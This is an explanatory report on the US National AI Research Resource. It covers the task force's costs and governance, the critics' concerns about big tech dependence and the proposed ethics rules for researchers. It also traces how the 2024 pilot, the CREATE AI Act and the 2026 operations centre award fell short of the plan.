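|---|---|---|
| Data | Open datasets | Legally protected data, such as health records |
| Priority | Easy access, including for classes | Confidentiality |
| Access | One sign-on for all resources | Vetted users with approved projects |
| Operation | Several providers under common rules | A specialised provider that also monitors security |
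| Start | At launch | Probably later, because the legal work takes longer |

The members also expected users to release publications, code and data from federally funded work where possible. Etzioni had asked for much the same in 2018, though by then it was also federal policy.

### What it would cost

The NAIRR Task Force planned to spend $750 million on resources every two years, so that a third of the system would be new each time. Each award would pay for up to six years of service. A computing centre would spend about 45% of its award on equipment and the rest on running it. Annual operations would cost $55 million to $65 million according to the report's summary, although its detailed budget adds start-up costs in the first year.

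| Item | Calculation | Six-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, data and other resources | 3 × $750 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operations | $70 million, then 5 × $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | 6 × $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | | $2.65 billion |

The report gives this total as about $2.6 billion. To estimate it, the members started with one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021. Meeting demand in those years would have cost about $53 million per 1,000 users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve only about 42,000 of the 150,000 people the plan aims to serve at full capacity. The plan can reach that target only if computing becomes much cheaper or many users, such as students, need far less of it than a typical researcher.

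The operations budget includes $10 million for integrating and curating data in the first year and $5 million a year after that. This looks modest given how much cleaning CORD-19 needed when it covered only one subject, although the task force hoped users would do much of the work themselves.

Suppose a researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. The planned $375 million a year for resources would cover about 625 such researchers. Divided among 150,000 users, it would give each $2,500 a year, enough for about one day of that researcher's use. A resource of the planned size could therefore support modest projects for many people or very intensive work for a few hundred, but not both.

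### Would the money strengthen the largest firms?

The sharpest criticism came from AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study the social effects of technology. They told the task force that the government would have to license the infrastructure from the same large companies that already dominated AI, because no public institution could soon build anything adequate without them. These companies also supply the software and working environments that shape how people do AI research. Public money would therefore, they argued, deepen researchers' dependence on the companies and make them harder to regulate.

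The critics cited one of the plan's own supporters, John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), who had said that building a supercomputer centre would be a huge mistake because it would be obsolete within a few years. They also pointed to the support of AWS, Google, IBM and Nvidia, which had backed the idea in 2020 and could expect to sell to it. The two groups used Etzioni's own work against the plan he was helping to write, citing the *Green AI* paper on the expense and environmental impact of large models. They wanted the money to go to scholarships, research on AI's effects on society, and public consultation with the communities that AI harms.

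Google and IBM replied that no company would have a monopoly if the resource used several clouds, according to FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*. Using several suppliers would keep researchers from depending on one firm, but it would not address the critics' concern about large firms as a group.

Public ownership is a better answer. A commentary in The Hill proposed paying for commercial cloud time at first while the government built public alternatives. On behalf of Stanford HAI, Ho, King and colleagues (2022) gave the task force similar advice in *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations*. They said renting is efficient in the short run, but owning machines costs less when demand is nearly continuous. A heavily used national resource would have that kind of demand.

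The critics also underrated what public institutions could do. Universities and national laboratories already ran large supercomputers, and the task force's plan relied on both these and commercial clouds. Replacing a third of the resources every two years would reduce the risk of obsolescence that worried Etchemendy. But publicly owned machines still need chips from private companies. NVIDIA's Ian Buck had told the 2018 hearing that the country's fastest supercomputer used 18,000 of his company's processors. The plan also set no minimum share for public machines and left the balance to the results of each funding round, so how far the critics were right would depend on later purchasing decisions. Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported that Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the 2021 objection, was still sceptical after the first trial began.

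### Should universities come first?

Ho and colleagues also advised the task force to admit only researchers at US universities and colleges for the first three years. They thought academic science had the greatest need, and companies did not face the same shortage of computing power and data. Letting businesses in would also slow the launch, because staff would have to decide which commercial projects served the public interest, and the country had 31.7 million small businesses. Small businesses could instead get subsidised loans for computing from other agencies.

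That number overstates the difficulty, because the task force proposed to admit only small firms with federal research grants, and by the Stanford group's own count the two main programs made 5,000 to 7,000 awards a year. The concern about need is harder to dismiss, since every hour of computing time a company uses is unavailable to a university. Stanford's researchers would have gained from the restriction, while Ai2 would have had to wait. Ho and colleagues did accept, however, that non-profits were closer to the resource's mission than businesses.

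The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank, took the opposite view and suggested giving eligible firms vouchers to buy computing time. The task force chose a position between the two, which admitted small grant-holding firms from the start but gave academics priority.

Under the final report, small businesses with federal funding would be among the primary users of the National AI Research Resource, while other private-sector researchers would have limited access. Russell Wald, who helped lead the 2022 advice, describes the terms differently in Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure National AI Research Resource*, saying that the small businesses would have access only "at limited levels".

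## Rules for research on the public resource, and what the government built

Researchers who were given time on the NAIRR would have had to follow rules on privacy and ethics. Etzioni was one of four task force members who drafted these rules in early 2022. The full task force kept most of the draft but limited its ethics board to an advisory role. The government has since built a much smaller resource than the task force planned. NSF did not mention an ethics board when it announced the centre that will run the resource.

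### The working group's draft

The other members of Etzioni's group were Daniela Braga, who runs the data company Defined.ai; Manish Parashar, the NSF co-chair; and Fred Streitz of the Department of Energy. Parashar presented their proposals to the task force on 16 February 2022. The group's slides, a draft that the members asked readers not to quote, do not credit any idea to Etzioni or any other member.

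On 26 January the group consulted three outside experts: Kate Crawford, founding director of the AI Now Institute; Aaminah Norris of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI; and Harlan Yu, who heads Upturn, a non-profit concerned with technology and civil rights. AI Now and Data & Society had together opposed the plan for the NAIRR only months earlier. The group also drew on the task force's December 2021 meeting, where danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, spoke. Rules on ethics could not resolve the two organisations' main objection, which was about dependence on large technology companies.

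Suppose a university team wants to train a face-recognition model on the NAIRR. Under the draft scheme, its project would go through these steps:

1. The team accepts a user agreement with requirements on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
2. Each member takes compulsory online training before getting access, and repeats it every year.
3. Reviewers assess the proposal's ethics along with its other merits. An ethics review board, an idea from the task force's governance group, helps them, and the team's funding agency can use its own checks.
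4. Once the work begins, NAIRR staff and the computing centres monitor data use, user activity and security.
5. The team reports regularly on privacy and civil rights. The ethics board assesses these reports, and the team publishes its methods and results.
6. If someone breaks the rules, staff follow a response plan that they prepared in advance, including how to communicate about it.

The group did not decide how often teams would report or what penalties they would face. It assumed people would use the resource only for research, so a team could build and study a face-recognition model there but could not run a face-recognition service for customers.

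Under the draft, staff would also keep an inventory of datasets with their origins and history, including a list of withdrawn ones. In 2019, for example, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people who had not agreed to be in it, but copies stayed in circulation and researchers kept using them. An inventory would alert the face-recognition team to the problem, and staff could keep the dataset off NAIRR machines, though they could not stop anyone from using a copy elsewhere.

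### What the task force kept and changed

The outline quickly won support. According to the White House, task force members agreed at the February meeting that the NAIRR needed a transparent way to vet research and datasets, regular reporting and user training. The details changed over the next eleven months, as the task force's interim and final reports show.

| | Draft, February 2022 | Interim report, May 2022 | Final report, January 2023 |
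|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | A board helps to assess proposals and project reports | Outside reviewers help to vet all research and resources | A board advises the operator, which develops and publishes the criteria |
| Training | Compulsory and yearly | Compulsory and yearly, but lighter for short classroom use | Compulsory and yearly |
| Reporting | Regular project reports on privacy and rights | Regular public reports from everyone involved | A public register of projects, their data and methods, plus yearly reports by the operator |
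| Violations | A response plan | A response plan, with a public account of what happened and the remedy | Procedures to report, judge and remedy violations |
| Datasets | An inventory with origins and withdrawals | The same, plus deliberately biased datasets for research | Quarantine for problem datasets and an archive of retired ones |

The biggest change was to the ethics board. In the final plan, it would have six to eight members and might meet only twice a year. It would still evaluate whether users were behaving ethically and handle complaints, but it could not examine every proposal. The task force based its cost estimate on an existing group of about 2,300 active projects. To review each of these once a year in two meetings, the board would have to get through 1,150 at a time. The operator's staff and review panels would therefore do most of the vetting, using criteria that the board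 had helped to write.

The members also left two requirements in the interim report out of the final privacy provisions. The first was that people from affected communities review high-risk datasets altered to protect privacy. The second was that the NAIRR check over the long term whether the research it supported led to violations of people's rights. These checks would have been difficult to run, since a community has no single representative and a published model can spread far beyond the team that built it. But without the long-term checks, the operator could approve a project that looked harmless and never learn how others later used its results.

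Other provisions became stronger. The archive of retired datasets would let researchers study biased data without treating it as sound. The task force also wanted a confidential way to report concerns about research, and stricter acceptance criteria for resources that people were likely to use in sensitive contexts.

### Could the rules slow research?

The draft from Etzioni's group called for balancing the burden of reports against the need for research to move quickly, but did not explain how. Training would probably be less of a burden than reporting. If it took two hours a year, the 150,000 users planned at full capacity would spend 300,000 hours on it, equal to about 150 people working full time. Two hours is still little to ask of a user who receives 1,000 hours of computing.

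Ethics review could cause longer delays. The task force wanted small requests answered within two weeks, which leaves little time for an ethics board to meet. Michael Bernstein of Stanford was on a panel of experts that addressed the task force in April 2022 and discussed ethics and society review boards, among other ideas (White House, 2022). He had helped to test such a board at Stanford, where researchers had to describe their project's risks to society, and how they would reduce them, before a grant was released. The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to repeat it. This suggests that researchers can tolerate such a review, but it does not show that the review prevented harm or that it would work for thousands of projects.

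Compulsory review is also in some tension with Etzioni's 2018 advice to regulate applications and leave research alone. The draft would have required review of research before there was any application to regulate. One reply is that the review was a condition of using a public resource, not a law, so a researcher who disliked it could do the same work on other machines without breaking any rule.

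That reply is legally sound, but it helps less if a college has no other access to large computers. Its researchers would have to accept the conditions or give up the work, while a company with its own chips could ignore them. The burden would fall mainly on the people the NAIRR was supposed to help, and the largest models, which companies build, would escape review. But the law required the plan to cover privacy and civil rights, and two of Etzioni's 2018 principles dealt with privacy and bias, so he may have seen the draft as applying those principles.

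### The pilot

The task force had suggested starting with a pilot on existing computers, which would wind down once the full NAIRR was running in its second year. President Biden ordered NSF to launch one in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The pilot began on 24 January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and other partners, including Ai2. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The first 35 projects received computing time that May.

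President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but an NSF spokesman later confirmed that the pilot was still operating, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration endorsed the project and called for a "lean and sustainable" NAIRR operation and more computing, models and data from private companies. In the same plan, it told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its AI risk framework. The task force had wanted the NAIRR's operator to draw on that framework when writing its ethics policies.

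The pilot grew quickly. By September 2025, when NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams, with 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. A year later NSF counted more than 800 projects. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives about 900, counting educators as well as research teams.

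The pilot's reviewers apply mostly practical tests. They judge whether a project fits the pilot's themes, whether its approach is feasible, whether the team is ready and how much computing it needs. The pilot also publishes a list of its projects with short descriptions, which partly serves the purpose of the register that the task force wanted. Projects must still follow universities' rules on research with human subjects and the terms of each company or computing centre that supplies a resource.

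NSF's September 2026 announcement and Bruch's account of the new centre mention neither an ethics board nor compulsory training in civil rights. The training they describe helps people use the resources. Bruch lists AI interpretability, security and trust among the NAIRR's goals, so trustworthy AI remains a subject for research, but the task force had also wanted it to be a condition for taking part.

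### The bill to make it permanent

An agency can run a pilot with the money and powers it already has, but a later administration can end it. Supporters in Congress have tried to establish the NAIRR in law through the CREATE AI Act. They first introduced it in July 2023, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024, but it expired at the end of that Congress without becoming law.

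Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a new House version in March 2025, and four senators introduced a companion bill in spring 2026. The House Science Committee approved an amended version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte told the committee that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Etzioni and his co-authors had raised a similar concern in *Green AI*.

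The House had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. No one voted against it in committee, so its slow progress seems to reflect low priority more than strong opposition. Obernolte has also put the NAIRR into a broader draft bill that would override many state AI laws. The broader bill could help the NAIRR get through Congress, but it would also tie it to a much more divisive dispute.

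MeriTalk reported that the House version relied on contributions from federal agencies and industry, with no new federal appropriations, so passing it would not fund the task force's plan. The task force had wanted Congress to authorise the NAIRR and fund it directly.

### The operations centre and the shortfall

Without waiting for the bill, NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which invited organisations to compete to run the NAIRR, with full proposals due by 4 February 2026. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), so the competition also offered a way to continue it.

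On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the award, worth $35 million over five years. It will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center to build a single portal, coordinate the suppliers and support users. Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas centre, served on the task force with Etzioni, and Frank Würthwein, who leads the new operation from San Diego, advised its members on governance in August 2021.

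The choice of two university centres fits the plan, which allowed a partnership to act as the independent operator. The money and reach are far smaller than planned.

| | Planned in January 2023 | In place by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of operator | Within 12 months of the programme's start | 31 months after the pilot began |
| Operating money | About $60 million a year | About $7 million a year |
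| Computing, data and other resources | $375 million a year in new funding | Mainly existing public machines and contributions from partners |
| Reach | 50,000 people at first, then 150,000 | More than 800 projects since 2024 |

The operating award averages less per year than the $10 million the task force set aside for the portal and technical integration alone. The task force's plan also included $15 million a year for advisory boards, governance and similar costs, about twice the new centre's whole annual budget. The centre would struggle to afford the full vetting scheme even if it wanted to restore it. According to Grantexec's listing of the competition, the award also doesn't cover research or buying infrastructure.

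Counting projects understates the number of people who benefit. The task force based its cost estimate on about 19,000 existing users across 2,300 projects, or roughly eight per project. At that rate, the pilot's 800 to 900 projects would have reached about 7,000 people, which fits NSF's description of "thousands of innovators and students". That is about a seventh of the 50,000 people the task force wanted to serve at the start. The real gap is probably wider, because the pilot's total covers two and a half years and not everyone used it at once. NSF has not published a figure for the pilot's computing hours that can be compared directly with the planned 48 to 60 million a year.

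NSF has also announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs and $83 million for research data systems, and the operations centre will coordinate with both. Together with the operating award, this comes to $218 million, about half of what the task force wanted to spend in a single year. The Texas centre's new national computing facility should also give NAIRR users more capacity, although NSF is building it for science in general.

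### The award to Ai2

In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia announced a separate $152 million project at Ai2 to build open AI models for science. NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. Ai2 agreed to release the models with their training data and code so that other researchers could study how they work and adapt them. NSF's share was more than twice the later award for the NAIRR operations centre.

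The project is separate from the NAIRR. NSF funded it through its programme for mid-sized research infrastructure. The money pays one team and its university partners to build models, while the NAIRR gives many teams access to computers, data and software for their own projects.

Etzioni stepped down as Ai2's chief executive almost three years before the award. The project's leader is Noah Smith, a researcher at Ai2 and the University of Washington who wrote *Green AI* with him.
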